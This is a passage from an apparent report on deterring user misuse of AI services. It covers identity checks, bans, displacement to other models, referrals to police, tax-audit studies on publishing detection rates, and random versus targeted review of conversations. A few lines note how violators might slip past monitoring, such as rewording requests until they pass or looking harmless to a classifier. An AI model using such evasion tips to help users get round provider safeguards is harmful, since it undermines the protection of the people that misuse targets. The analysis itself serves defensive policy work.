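Providers can make a ban last by tying it to something harder to replace than an email address. Anthropic uses identity documents for this. *Identity verification on Claude* explains that some users must present a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic may ask for these when someone tries to use certain capabilities, or as part of routine integrity and safety checks.

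The new rules on identity documents in Anthropic's privacy policy were due to take effect on 8 July 2026. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), a company spokesperson said the checks would apply to a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and would let them appeal instead of losing the account outright. A legitimate user could then clear up a false positive, while a violator would have to decide whether to attach a real name to the account.

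Identity checks could matter a great deal to people who violate the policy for a living, because they make banned accounts more expensive to replace. Suppose a scam worker earns $40 a day from an account that costs $15 to replace. Even with a ban every day, the worker still makes $25 a day. If a replacement costs $200 and accounts last four days on average, bans cost $50 a day and the worker loses money. The daily cost of bans is the replacement cost divided by the number of days an account survives, so faster detection and harder re-entry each make the other more effective. This calculation applies only if the worker can't switch to another service.

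One drawback of identity checks is the loss of privacy. The updated policy mentions a template of the user's facial geometry along with the document and selfie. Persona, an outside company, collects and holds the documents and selfies. Anthropic can access the records when needed, such as to review an appeal, and says it doesn't copy the images or train models on the data. Users still have to trust both companies with documents that are harder to change than a password after a leak.

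Identity checks can also shut out people who have done nothing wrong. In October 2026, Claude users with Russian passports said that Anthropic had blocked them right after they uploaded them. One was a paying customer living in New Zealand, where Anthropic officially offers Claude, and others lived in Georgia and Armenia. Meduza pointed out that the policy restricts where Claude can be used and doesn't mention citizenship. Anthropic had not commented, so the passports may not have been the reason. Another user published Anthropic's letter to him, which cited "a large number of signals" of violations without naming one. Neither the recipient of such a letter nor anyone who reads it online can tell from it what to do differently.

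Since about 2 November 2026, OpenAI has limited how many paid ChatGPT accounts a person can use on one device or pay for with one card. ctsd reports that logging out of one account doesn't free a place for another, and that OpenAI hasn't published the limits. The stated aim is to stop customers from stacking several cheap subscriptions instead of buying an expensive one. Any effect on returning violators is therefore a side effect, and nobody has published a measurement of it. Users have to do less for these checks than for a passport scan, but the provider has to recognise devices and link payments across accounts. A family or small office that shares a computer could reach the limit without breaking any rule on misuse.

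Sharing information between companies can raise Q, the burden of switching providers, because the next provider may already know about the violator. Identity checks and device limits instead raise R, the burden of returning to the same provider. Most published examples of sharing so far involve organised networks, such as the scam centre that OpenAI investigated after a tip from WhatsApp. For individual users, Anthropic says identity data stays with the company and its fraud-prevention partners unless the law requires disclosure. A ban linked to a passport at Anthropic should therefore not affect that person's access to OpenAI.

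A common list of banned people would close that gap, but one provider's mistake could lock someone out of every major AI service, and the user would have to find out which company was responsible. 机器之心 mentions a security researcher whom OpenAI banned for "Cyber Abuse" after he used ChatGPT for reverse engineering (taking software apart to see how it works). The company apologised and restored the account after 11 days. With a shared list, he could have lost access to all the leading models for those 11 days. Sharing technical details of an attack, or evidence about a confirmed criminal network, carries less of this risk than sharing names.

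### Displacement to other models

A ban prevents less harm when banned users move to another service. Suppose a provider bans 100 people who would each have done one unit of harm. Thirty give up, and 70 switch to a weaker model and do half as much harm. The ban prevents 65 units of harm, although the provider records a reduction of 100. If the other model is just as useful for causing harm, the ban prevents only 30 units.

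The public evidence of displacement consists of individual cases, such as the influence operators who turned up on Anthropic's platform after OpenAI had banned them, and the campaign against Japan's prime minister that apparently went ahead after ChatGPT had refused to plan it. These cases prove that displacement occurs, but not how often, because investigators find only the groups that reappear where they can see them.

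There is also evidence that people don't regard the leading models as interchangeable. The Tumbler Ridge attacker had a second account with the company that had banned her first one. Russian users took the trouble to reach Claude even though Anthropic doesn't offer it in Russia. And someone who pays $200 a month for ChatGPT presumably values it at least that much more than the free alternatives. Q is well above zero for these people.

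Downloadable models weaken bans more than rival services do. Someone who runs such a model on their own computer has no account to close, and the developer doesn't see their conversations. The licence may forbid fraud or weapons development, but the developer usually has no way to notice a violation. A person who switches to one of these models therefore escapes detection as well as the ban. But running one takes suitable hardware and some skill, and the model may be less capable.

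How much losing an account matters depends on the task. Translating a romance scammer's messages or writing fifty angry comments doesn't require the best model available, so a banned user loses almost nothing by switching to another one. The loss is greater for work that only the strongest models can do, such as a difficult cyberattack. Bans should therefore be better at deterring misuse that needs the newest capabilities, but this advantage is temporary, because once a downloadable model is good enough for a task, people can keep using it for that task whatever its developer decides later.

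Research on policing gives more reason for hope. Some police forces concentrate patrols on "hot spots", the few addresses or street corners where much of a city's crime occurs. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin describes a review of nine evaluations of this approach, all but two of which found significant reductions in crime. The review found no sign that much crime had moved to the surrounding streets, and in some studies crime fell there too. A robber who knows one street may not want to work on another, and some offences are only possible in one place. A chatbot user isn't tied to a location and can switch to a rival service in seconds. The booter market is probably a better comparison. Seized sites that came back lost 80–90% of their visitors, yet attacks recovered within about six weeks, which suggests that many customers found another seller.

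A group of providers could estimate how many banned users move to another service by comparing records of the people they had recently banned. They would need a way to match those people without revealing everyone else's identity, and they would miss anyone who had switched to a downloadable model. The estimate would therefore be a minimum, but it would be better than each company assuming that everyone it banned had stopped misusing AI.

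### Lawsuits against people who misuse AI

A lawsuit can be a much harsher penalty than losing an account. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group it later called Storm-2139 in a federal court in Virginia. According to Microsoft, the group used stolen customer credentials to get into the company's AI services, then resold the access to people who used it to make material that included fake sexual images of celebrities. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025, Microsoft named four alleged developers, living in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing criminal referrals.

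Microsoft reported that the seizure and the court filings set members of the group against each other. Some speculated about whom the company had identified, some wrote to its lawyers to blame other members, and others retaliated by publishing the lawyers' personal details. The case evidently worried people in a way that a ban would not have. Microsoft did not report whether anyone stopped misusing AI as a result, and the seizure would have disrupted the group even if nobody had been afraid.

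Suing someone requires a name or a way to find one, and collecting damages from a defendant abroad can be difficult. It also requires a legal wrong serious enough to justify a court case. Stealing credentials and selling access clearly qualifies, while a person who once asked a chatbot for a phishing email has mainly broken a contract. Lawsuits therefore make more sense against groups that build a business on misuse. They add almost nothing to the loss an ordinary violator expects, unless that person overestimates the chance of being sued.

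### Certainty and severity

Criminologists usually favor catching more offenders over punishing them more harshly. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a US Justice Department summary of Nagin's 2013 review, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Taken on its own, this suggests that AI providers should improve their monitoring and not worry much about whether bans hurt.

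The evidence behind that conclusion concerns much harsher penalties. Nagin discusses a California law that threatened people who had two serious convictions with at least 25 years in prison for a third. It reduced their arrests by about 20%, at a cost that probably far exceeded the benefit. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect, and neither did the harsher treatment young people face when they reach adulthood. In one survey, young men who came of age thought they were 5.2 percentage points more likely to go to jail for stealing a car, but there was no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

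Nagin concludes that lengthening an already long sentence deters few additional crimes, but that short sentences can deter. He cites a randomised trial with people who had not paid court-ordered fines. The imminent threat of jail, even for a short time, made many of them pay. He infers that a near-certain punishment must still be unpleasant, though it need only be "sufficiently costly".

An account that someone can replace for $15 may fail that test. The economic model supports the same conclusion. If the provider raises the perceived chance of being caught from 10% to 30%, the spammer's expected penalty rises by $3 when a ban costs $15, and by $40 when it costs $200. So the finding that severity matters little shouldn't be applied to AI bans, many of which are close to no penalty. In *Getting Deterrence Right*, Mears and Stafford (2025) make the related criticism that most studies look at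 certainty, severity or speed alone, although every punishment combines all three and the effect of one may depend on the others. They think it remains unclear under what conditions legal punishment deters crime.

Arrests and chatbot bans also differ in the shame they bring. Nagin suggests that the risk of arrest deters people partly because family, friends and employers may find out, whatever the court decides later. A chatbot ban usually happens in private, and the user need not tell anyone, so this informal punishment is absent.

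Reporting violators to the police can restore a real penalty, but for most of them the chance of police action is small. If a provider catches 20% of violators and refers one in 50 of those, and the police act on one referral in ten, only 0.04% of violators face police action (0.20 × 0.02 × 0.10). If police action costs a person the equivalent of $100,000, referral adds $40 to the expected penalty, while a ban that costs the user $15 adds $3. Referral therefore makes up most of the expected penalty in this example, but criminologists have the least confidence in deterrence that relies on rare, severe punishment, and users who have never heard of referrals won't take them into account.

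The best reason to refer a dangerous user to the police is therefore that officers can act directly, such as by visiting the person or removing weapons. Loosening referral criteria mainly to frighten other users would expose more innocent people to the police for an uncertain gain. For ordinary violations, the trial with unpaid fines supports a smaller threat that users can see coming, in which the provider gives a clear final warning and reliably suspends those who ignore it. Warned users can still keep their history and subscription by stopping, whereas after a permanent ban the provider has nothing left to threaten them with.

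## Whether publishing detection rates and methods helps or hurts

A threat deters only people who know about it, so a provider has to decide how much to reveal about its enforcement. It can tell users that it enforces its rules, how often it catches violators, how it chooses whom to check, and what happened in individual cases. Telling users that monitoring exists gives violators almost no useful information. Publishing the detection rate may reassure would-be violators who had assumed it was higher, and publishing the selection method may show them how to avoid being checked. Reports on individual cases can deter some readers but show others how to evade enforcement.

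Tax authorities face the same choices, and Uruguay's let researchers test what happens when taxpayers learn how rare audits are.

### Telling firms the odds

*Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (Bérgolo, Ceni and colleagues, 2017) examines letters that Uruguay's tax authority sent to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms in August 2015. The firms paid an average of about $11,800 a year in tax, mostly value-added tax (VAT). The authority could not cross-check their paper invoices by computer, so it relied heavily on audits to find evasion.

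The study compared different wordings of a certified letter that every firm received. The routine version contained general information about the tax authority. For most firms in the main experiment, the letter added the probability that auditors would check the firm's current tax return within three years, which averaged 11.7%, and the penalty for evasion, which averaged 30.6% of the unpaid tax. Some firms instead read that evading taxes doubles the chance of an audit. Others read a list of what the country could afford if tax evasion fell by 10%, including nine elementary schools, 80 patrol cars and 660 teachers.

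The researchers needed the audit figures to vary by chance, but the authority could not send out false ones. They therefore calculated each firm's figures from a different random sample of 50 similar firms. One shop owner might read that the audit probability was 5% and a similar owner that it was 20%, and both figures would be genuine estimates.

| Added to the routine letter | Extra VAT paid in the first year | Second year |
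|---|---|---|
| Audit probability and penalty | 7.0% | About half as large, not clearly different from zero |
| "Evading doubles your chance of an audit" | 7.1% | About half as large |
| Public services that evasion costs | 5.1% | 0.4%, not clearly different from zero |

Firms that received the audit figures also paid more of their other taxes, so they were not just moving their cheating from one tax to another. An earlier study had estimated that Uruguayan firms evaded 26% of the VAT they owed, which means they paid $74 of every $100 due. A 7% increase brings that to about $79 and removes a fifth of the evasion. (Bérgolo and colleagues put the reduction at 27%, but they divide 7 by 26, which treats a percentage of tax paid as a percentage of tax due.)

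Nine months after the letters, the researchers surveyed some of the firms. Firms that received no information about audits estimated the probability of being audited within three years at 40.7% on average, more than three times the true figure. Those that received the audit figures estimated it at 35.2%. The letter with those figures therefore made audits seem less likely, yet the firms that received it paid more tax.

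The economic model of deterrence predicts the opposite. It also predicts that a firm told that its audit probability is 20% will pay more tax than a similar firm told 5%, and this did not happen either. When the researchers fitted a version of the model to Uruguay's evasion rate, it predicted about 4.5% more tax for each additional percentage point of stated audit probability. The measured change was −0.06%, with a margin of error of about half a percent.

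In a separate test with a more direct threat, the authority told about 4,000 firms it already considered risky that it would audit a randomly chosen share of their group the following year. It told half of the firms that the share was 25% and the other half that it was 50%, and it committed itself to both figures. The two halves did not clearly differ in how much they paid. The 50% firms paid an estimated 5% or so more, which could be chance, so this test alone can't rule out a modest response to the odds of an audit.

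### Fear or arithmetic

Bérgolo and colleagues attribute these results to fear. On their account, the thought of an audit alarms business owners equally however likely the audit is, which psychologists call probability neglect. The threat of an audit would then deter owners even when an audit is unlikely.

The researchers considered two other explanations, but neither fits the evidence well. The first is that the letters only reminded owners about audits they had forgotten. That effect should wear off within days, and a reminder of a 25% risk should still work better than a reminder of a 2% risk. The second is that the letters reached someone who did not decide how much tax to pay. That is unlikely in such small firms, three quarters of which had five or fewer employees, and it would not explain why payments rose.

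The result for the public-services letter is harder to explain by fear of audits, because that letter raised payments by 5.1% without mentioning audits. Given the statistical uncertainty of both estimates, chance could easily explain the gap between 5.1% and 7.0%. Much of the first-year effect may have come from any pointed message about evasion from the tax authority. The audit letters look better in the second year, but by then their effect is uncertain too.

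Nobody measured fear in the Uruguayan firms. The evidence for it comes from laboratory studies and from surveys elsewhere, such as an American one in which 61% of taxpayers said fear of an audit influenced their reporting. The survey of beliefs is also weaker evidence than the tax data. Only about a quarter of the invited firms responded. The tax authority targets likely evaders, so a firm that had started paying in full had good reason to think an audit less likely. The lower estimates of audit risk could therefore partly result from better compliance.

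These doubts concern why the letters worked, and they don't change the finding more useful to AI providers, that compliance did not fall when an authority disclosed odds far below what people believed. But the firms learned the odds from a certified letter signed by the head of the tax authority. A figure in an online report would reach fewer people and alarm them less. Anyone who looked it up, though, would probably be thinking about the odds.

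### When people do respond to the number

Stated probabilities strongly affect behavior in some laboratory experiments. In *Nudging tax compliance* (Di Bartolomeo, Fedeli and Papa, 2026), 192 students in Rome played 32 rounds of a game in which they earned income and decided how much to declare. In rounds without a message, 79% of decisions involved some evasion when the audit probability was 25%, compared with 61% when it was 50% and 38% when it was 75%.

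The students knew the probability of an audit before each decision, and their screens calculated what they would keep with and without one. A Uruguayan shop owner had only a letter, and many other things to think about during the year. People may respond to the odds when they see the calculation, and otherwise mainly to the thought of enforcement.

The Rome experiment also measured the effect of a message with no new information. In some rounds, half of the students received a short reminder. Everyone knew that the computer had picked the recipients at random and that the audit probability was 50% for all. Recipients evaded in 47% of decisions and the others in 63%. Once other factors were taken into account, the reminder had no clear effect on how much income evaders hid. A message that signalled a higher audit probability added little to the effect of the higher probability itself.

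If AI users react the same way, a brief notice that the usage policy applies and that the provider enforces it could prevent some violations, even without any figures. But the students may have exaggerated the effect, because someone who gets a message in one round and none in the next can guess what the experimenters are studying.

*Testing Enforcement Strategies in the Field* (2009) reports on letters sent to people suspected of not paying their television licence fee. Any letter increased payment substantially. A legal threat that stressed a high risk of detection increased it further, while a moral appeal did not. The threat's extra effect suggests that perceived risk matters outside the laboratory too. But because the study compared a frightening letter with milder ones, it can't show whether stating a 60% chance of detection would have worked better than stating a 30% chance.

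*Getting the word out* (Alm, Jackson and McKee, 2009) reports that the effect of announcing audit results depends on whether taxpayers already know the audit rate. The 2006 working paper by Alm and colleagues gives the share of income that students declared in each version of their tax game. Audit rates ranged from 5% to 40%.

| | Last round's audit results kept private | Last round's audit results announced |
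|---|---|---|
| Students knew the audit rate | 51.5% | 44.5% |
| Students did not know the audit rate | 59.4% | 64.6% |

Hearing how many people the computer had audited and what fines they had paid was associated with more honest reporting among students who did not know the audit rate, but less honest reporting among those who did. One possible reason is that students who already knew the rate learned only how small the fines were.

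Compliance was also lower in both columns when participants knew the rate, by 8 and 20 percentage points. The economic model predicts this for people who had overestimated the risk, because cheating was profitable on average at most of the rates in the experiment. The 2009 paper nevertheless advises tax authorities to announce audit rates credibly in advance and to emphasise how many audits they carried out the year before. In the working paper, the support for announcing rates comes from a statistical model that estimates the benefit as 6.7 percentage points multiplied by the audit rate. At the experiment's average rate of 21%, the benefit is only 1.4 points, and the simple averages show a decrease in compliance instead. Both results are uncertain because the groups contained only 32 to 72 students each.

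### If users believe 30% and the truth is 5%

Suppose a provider catches 5% of violations and considers publishing that figure. Losing an account would cost each user $100. A thousand users are tempted to violate the policy, and their possible gains are spread evenly between $0 and $50. They all believe the provider catches 30% of violations, so they expect a violation to cost them $30 on average. The 600 who would gain less than that hold back, and the other 400 go ahead.

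If everyone believes the published figure, their expected penalty drops to $5. Only 100 people now hold back, and violations rise from 400 to 900. The provider has lost most of its deterrence even though its monitoring is no worse.

People rarely accept a new figure completely. In the Uruguayan survey, firms that had read the audit figures were about a fifth closer to the truth than the others. If AI users adjusted their estimate by the same proportion, it would drop from 30% to 25%, and 500 people would go ahead.

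Users may also ignore the published detection rate and respond to the reminder that enforcement exists. The letters in Uruguay reduced evasion by about a fifth. A notice with the same effect would reduce violations from 400 to 320, whatever detection rate it gave.

Suppose another 1,000 people with the same possible gains believe the provider catches only 1% of violations. Of these, 980 break the rules. Publishing the true rate would show this group that they are more likely to be caught than they thought.

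| What happens after publication | Violators among 1,000 who believed 30% | Violators among 1,000 who believed 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing published | 400 | 980 |
| Users accept 5% and calculate | 900 | 900 |
| Users move a fifth of the way towards 5% and calculate | 500 | 964 |
| Users ignore the figure but respond to the reminder | 320 | 784 |

If users weigh their risk of being caught, publishing the detection rate adds 500 violators in the group that overestimated the risk and removes 80 in the group that underestimated it. Publication would then reduce violations overall only if the underestimators outnumbered the overestimators by more than six to one. If users instead respond to being reminded of enforcement, publication reduces violations in both groups, but so would a notice that doesn't include the rate.

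A provider therefore needs to know how likely its users think detection is before it can predict the effect of publishing the rate. Taxpayers tend to overestimate the risk of an audit, perhaps because they have heard about audits all their lives. AI users may be more divided, so a survey would need to report how many belong to each of the two groups, not just an average. The provider could then show randomly chosen users a notice with the detection rate, a notice without it, or no notice, and compare their later violations.

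Publishing the detection rate would matter less for professionals, who can estimate it from their own losses. If a scam centre has run 2,000 fraudulent conversations and the provider has caught about 100, the centre's managers already know that the rate is near 5%. Secrecy mainly keeps casual users from learning the rate.

The effect also depends on the period the published figure covers. The letters in Uruguay gave the probability of an audit within three years because each audit covered three years of returns. The annual probability would have been less impressive, at around 4%. Similarly, if the risks were independent, a 5% chance of detection per violation would give someone who violates the policy once a month for a year a 46% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.95¹²). But a disguise that works once will often work again, so the provider should measure the yearly figure from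 its own records before publishing it.

A provider that inflated its detection rate would be lying to its users, whatever the effect on deterrence, and the scam centre in the example would know it. Keeping quiet is more defensible, but the provider would still benefit from a mistake it could correct. Bérgolo and colleagues raise a related concern that tax authorities that deliberately promote fear may cause anxiety in people who have done nothing wrong.

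### Keeping the selection method secret

The American tax service publishes how often it audits each income group but keeps secret the formula it uses to score returns for suspicion. *Can Transparency Hurt?* (Tan and Yim, 2011) describes a legal battle for information that the researcher Susan Long and her husband began in 1972 and that lasted more than 15 years. Their first victory established that the service could not withhold its audit rates or its basic operating manual. The manual has since appeared online, but with one section missing and some details blacked out.

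The case for secrecy is that taxpayers could use the audit formula to make an audit unlikely, whereas they can use the audit rate only to estimate their risk. In 1994 the statistician Amir Aczel, working from the outside, found that people whose itemised deductions were below 35% of their income were almost never audited, and that those who deducted 44% or more almost always were. Someone with an income of $60,000 and real deductions of $9,000 could therefore claim $20,000, or 33%, with little fear of an audit. If many people did so, the formula would miss them and mostly pick out honest taxpayers with unusually large deductions.

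Aczel's work also shows that secrecy is imperfect, and it should weaken faster in AI, where users can keep rewording a request and see which versions are refused. Details that produce no immediate reaction remain hidden, such as how many flags lead to a human review or how the provider links accounts. Publishing a review threshold of five flags a month would encourage people to stop at four.

Tan and Yim tested whether disclosing how audits are selected reduces compliance. Students in groups of eight each received an income of either €25 or €10 and reported it to a computer. A student with the high income could save €10 in tax by claiming the low one, but if audited had to pay back that €10 plus a €10 fine. In one version, students knew only that each low-income report had a 40% chance of an audit. A lie therefore earned €2 on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10).

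In another version, students knew the whole rule. The computer would audit two low-income reports per group, or all of them if there were two or fewer. Each low-income report had a 67% chance of an audit if the group had three and a 25% chance if it had eight. In theory, the two versions should deter equally well. Students with high incomes reported honestly 39% of the time when they knew only the average and 43% of the time when they knew the rule, but the difference was not statistically significant.

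A third version kept the disclosed rule but gave 90% of students the high income, up from 50%. Honest reporting rose to 66%. Because so few students had the low income, the rule would usually guarantee an audit of a liar if the other seven students reported honestly.

Tan and Yim take the third version as evidence that full disclosure can increase compliance. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it had no version in which students knew only the average audit rate and 90% of them had high incomes, so the distribution of incomes could account for the whole increase. The comparison between 39% and 43% is fairer, but each version had only four sessions of 16 students, too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

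The disclosed rule also differed from the ones that tax authorities and AI providers keep secret. Students could avoid an audit only by reporting a high income, which meant paying the full tax, so knowing the rule did not help them disguise a lie. A provider can check whether a violator who knows one of its detection rules could escape it without giving up the violation. Users can evade a list of suspicious phrases by choosing other words, but nothing they type changes their odds of being selected for random review.

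General statements about methods also seem fairly safe. The Uruguayan tax authority told firms that it uses data on thousands of taxpayers to detect likely evaders and aims most of its audits at them. Payments rose by 7.1%, and the firms learned nothing that would help them avoid suspicion. An AI provider could likewise tell users that it looks at patterns across conversations, without publishing the patterns.

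### Announcing where checks will fall

Besides its detection methods, a provider can disclose which kinds of misuse it watches most closely. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) analyses when such announcements help, using police patrols as the main example.

On a hypothetical 100-mile road, the police can patrol only some of the miles. Speeding saves a driver $5 worth of time per mile, and the fine on a patrolled mile is $30. If the police announce which miles they patrol, drivers slow down there and speed everywhere else. If the police keep the locations secret, drivers weigh the $5 against the average fine per mile.

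| Miles patrolled | Average fine per mile if locations are secret | Miles driven legally if secret | Miles driven legally if announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $3 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | $6 | 100 | 20 |

With 10 patrols, keeping the locations secret deters nobody because the chance of a fine is too low, while announcing them protects 10 miles. With 20 patrols, secrecy deters speeding on the whole road, and an announcement would protect only 20 miles. Secrecy becomes the better choice at about 17 patrols, where the average fine reaches $5. Real drivers differ in how much they value their time, so the change would be more gradual. Lazear applies the same reasoning to school tests. Students who find learning hard should know exactly what a test will cover, because they may study nothing if they could be tested on everything.

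An AI provider with few reviewers may be in the same position as the police with 10 patrols. Suppose it can closely review requests in only two of 20 areas of misuse. If spreading its reviewers over all 20 would deter almost nobody, the provider does better to concentrate them on the two most harmful areas and tell users that it watches those closely. Some misuse may then shift to the other 18 areas, which is an improvement if it does less harm there.

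In a laboratory experiment reported in *Audit Certainty, Audit Productivity, and Taxpayer Compliance*, Alm and McKee had 144 students play a tax game in which the computer audited between 5% and 40% of them. In some sessions, students learned before declaring their income whether they would be audited. Those who expected an audit declared nearly everything, but those who knew they would not be audited declared much less, and total compliance was lower than in the sessions where nobody knew in advance.

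By Lazear's reasoning, announcing should have done better at the lower audit rates, because the threat was too weak to make cheating unprofitable. It did worse overall because many students had been declaring income even though the odds favoured cheating, and they stopped once they knew they would not be audited. Secrecy works better when people are more cautious than the odds require. In the road example, if drivers believe there are 20 patrols when there are 10, they drive legally for all 100 miles. A provider whose users greatly overestimate its detection rate therefore has less reason to announce where its checks will fall.

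Readers can also learn from what an announcement leaves out. If a provider publishes high detection rates for terrorism and child abuse material but nothing about fraud, scammers may conclude that it rarely catches fraud. The provider can reduce this problem by truthfully stating that it also monitors the remaining areas, without giving separate rates for any of them.

### Publishing individual cases

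News about other people's punishment can deter those who hear it. *Deterrence through Word of Mouth* (2009) studied households that had to pay a television licence fee. Snowfall affected how much work inspectors did in different places, which let the researchers use variation unrelated to how many people were evading. Where inspectors did more, compliance also rose significantly among households that had never dealt with them. The researchers ruled out other ways the information could have spread and concluded that neighbours had told each other.

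AI users have no neighbours to tell them about bans, so a provider that wants them to know has to publish cases itself. In the tax game by Alm and colleagues, messages that someone had been audited raised compliance by about three percentage points, while messages that someone had escaped an audit lowered it by only about one point. But the effect of Twitter warnings about suspended accounts faded within a month, so a provider would have to keep publishing.

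Publishing detailed cases also carries some of the risk of publishing a selection method. The details can teach violators what to avoid, as when "Stop News" largely gave up AI images. They can also help other investigators, and OpenAI recognised people it had banned in a case that Anthropic published. Ordinary users need to know only the conduct and the penalty, so a provider can publish those and privately send other companies any technical details that would help violators adapt.

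## How to divide monitoring between random and targeted checks

A provider can't work out its detection rate from its enforcement records, because they contain only the violations it caught. It can estimate how many it missed by reviewing conversations it has no reason to suspect, but this leaves its reviewers less time for conversations that look dangerous.

For targeted checks, reviewers choose cases that look suspicious, and for random checks they draw cases by lottery. Tax authorities have long combined the two and have measured what each contributes.

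### What each kind of check misses

Suppose one in 2,000 conversations violates a provider's usage policy, but the rate is one in ten among conversations its classifier flags. Reviewers will find about 100 violations if they read 1,000 flagged conversations, but most likely one or none if they read 1,000 random ones. Targeted checks are therefore a better use of their time for stopping violators.

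But a provider learns little from targeted checks about misuse it doesn't already suspect. Suppose the provider trained its classifier mainly on English examples, and the classifier misses fraud in Tagalog. Reviewers never see those conversations, so the provider can't use them to train the next classifier, which misses them too. The provider's records look the same as they would if there were no Tagalog fraud. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the provider has labels only for the cases it chose to check. Scammers who discover the gap can keep exploiting it.

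Random checks cover every language and topic in proportion to its use, so every group of users faces some chance of review. In taxation this helps deter evasion, but AI providers handle too many conversations for it to deter much misuse. A provider that reviews 20,000 conversations out of a billion checks one in 50,000. If someone held 1,000 fraudulent conversations, reviewers would have only a 2% chance of seeing any of them.

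Random checks are useful mainly because they reveal what a provider's targeted checks miss. If a random sample contains ten violations, a disguise used in a fifth of all violations will appear at least once about 89% of the time, but one used in a fiftieth will appear only about 18% of the time. A rare disguise can therefore go unnoticed through several samples.

### How the American tax service combines them

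The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a small random sample of returns under its National Research Program. These research audits made up about 2% of all audits of 2014 returns, according to Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*. The IRS uses the results to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay on time, and to build the secret formula that scores returns for targeted audits.

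According to the IRS's *National Research Program Overview* (2023), research audits that change nothing are as important as those that find large errors, because the audit-selection formula needs accurate returns to compare with inaccurate ones. An AI provider can likewise use the thousands of harmless conversations that reviewers read in random checks to train a classifier to recognize ordinary use, including chemistry homework and novels about murder.

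Random audits are expensive, and the IRS has cut them sharply. According to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the office that audits the government for Congress, the sample was 45,000 returns in 2001, between 12,500 and 14,200 a year from 2006 to 2015, and has usually been 4,000 or fewer since then. To learn more from the smaller sample, the IRS now uses AI models to group returns by how much each might reveal about new kinds of underpayment, and draws 1,500 at random from those groups. Every return has some chance of selection, so these audits can still support an estimate for the whole population. The IRS also adds 2,500 returns that the models rate as likely to need a large correction.

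With the new design, the IRS learns more about rich taxpayers and less about some others. The sample used to include more than 2,500 people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers, and now includes fewer than 500. IRS officials told GAO that the smaller sample will also make the overall estimate less certain.

Results also arrive slowly. The IRS published its estimate for 2014 to 2016 in October 2022. Johnson notes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the agency's latest projection, $696 billion for 2022, still relies on audits of returns from those years. A provider couldn't use figures that old, because its users, models and safeguards can change within months, but reading a conversation takes far less time than auditing a tax return.

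Random audits don't guarantee good targeting. TIGTA, the Treasury inspector general that oversees the IRS, once found that in most categories, the returns with the highest scores did not lead to larger tax assessments than lower-scoring ones. TIGTA recommended that the IRS find out why, but the IRS disagreed and said its research audits supported the scoring formula.

It can also be hard to say which of two targeting systems is better. The IRS has tested an AI model for choosing which individual tax returns to audit, and TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) reports that the model would bring in more tax per hour of work but lead to more audits that find nothing. The IRS had not yet decided whether to use it. A classifier that finds more serious violations per hour of review could likewise put more innocent users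 under suspicion.

### Drawing cases with adjustable odds

The IRS runs its random and targeted audits separately. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, developed a way to do both jobs with one set of audits. The team, which included IRS staff, called it Adaptive Bin Sampling. It works as follows:

1. A model learns from past audits to predict how much unpaid tax an audit of each return would find.
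2. The authority can audit a few returns with the highest predictions outright.
3. For the other returns, it turns each prediction r into a score, for example with the formula exp(αr). If α is zero, every return gets the same score. The larger α is, the further the risky returns pull ahead.
4. It groups returns with similar scores into bins.
5. It draws a bin by lottery, with odds proportional to the bin's average score, and picks a return at random from that bin. It repeats this until it has used up its budget.
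6. After the audits, it divides each result by the chance that the return had of being selected, and adds up these figures to estimate the total for the whole population.
7. It adds the new results to the model's training data and starts again.

Step 6 corrects for the uneven odds of review. Suppose a provider's classifier sorts 10,000 conversations into 9,000 that look harmless and 1,000 that look suspicious. Reviewers read 100 of the first group and find one violation, then read 200 of the second and find 40. Each harmless-looking conversation had a 1 in 90 chance of review, so the one violation found there stands for 90. Each suspicious one had a 1 in 5 chance, so those 40 stand for 200. The estimated total is 290 violations, or 2.9% of all conversations. Dividing the 41 violations found by the 300 conversations reviewed would have given 13.7%.

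Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson method. It is unbiased, meaning its errors average out to zero over many repetitions, but a single estimate can be far off. The estimate would have been 200 if reviewers had happened to find no violations among the harmless-looking conversations, and 380 if they had found two.

Henderson and colleagues tested their method on the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014, for which they knew the true results. In each simulated year, each method chose 600 returns from more than 10,000. All methods chose at random for the first two years, because audit results took a year to arrive. The table shows averages over 20 repetitions. The last column combines the two kinds of error by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

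| How the method chose returns | Unpaid tax found | Audits that found under $200 | Systematic error in the estimate | Random spread | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7 million | 53% | 1.5% | 14.7% | 15% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $40.5 million | 38% | 0.6% | 24.5% | 25% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 37% | 16.4% | 8.8% | 19% |
| Mostly highest predictions, some at random | $41.3 million | 38% | 6.1% | 7.5% | 10% |

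Adaptive Bin Sampling found more than three times as much unpaid tax as purely random selection, but the differences between it and the two methods below it could be due to chance. Its estimates had almost no systematic error, but individual estimates varied so much that they were usually further from the truth than those of the last method, which used the model to predict the results for everyone who hadn't been audited.

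Henderson and colleagues still consider the model-based estimates unacceptable for many public purposes. More audits reduce random error but not systematic error. The researchers could measure the systematic error only because they already had the right answers, which a provider wouldn't have. A provider could use a model's estimate from month to month and regularly compare it with an estimate from a purely random sample.

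The test also assumed that taxpayers wouldn't react to how they were selected. Scammers do react, and if they learn to look harmless, they end up in the bin the provider checks least. Giving every bin a minimum chance of review, which Henderson and colleagues include as an option, limits how much scammers can gain by looking harmless.

### Whether high-risk people respond more

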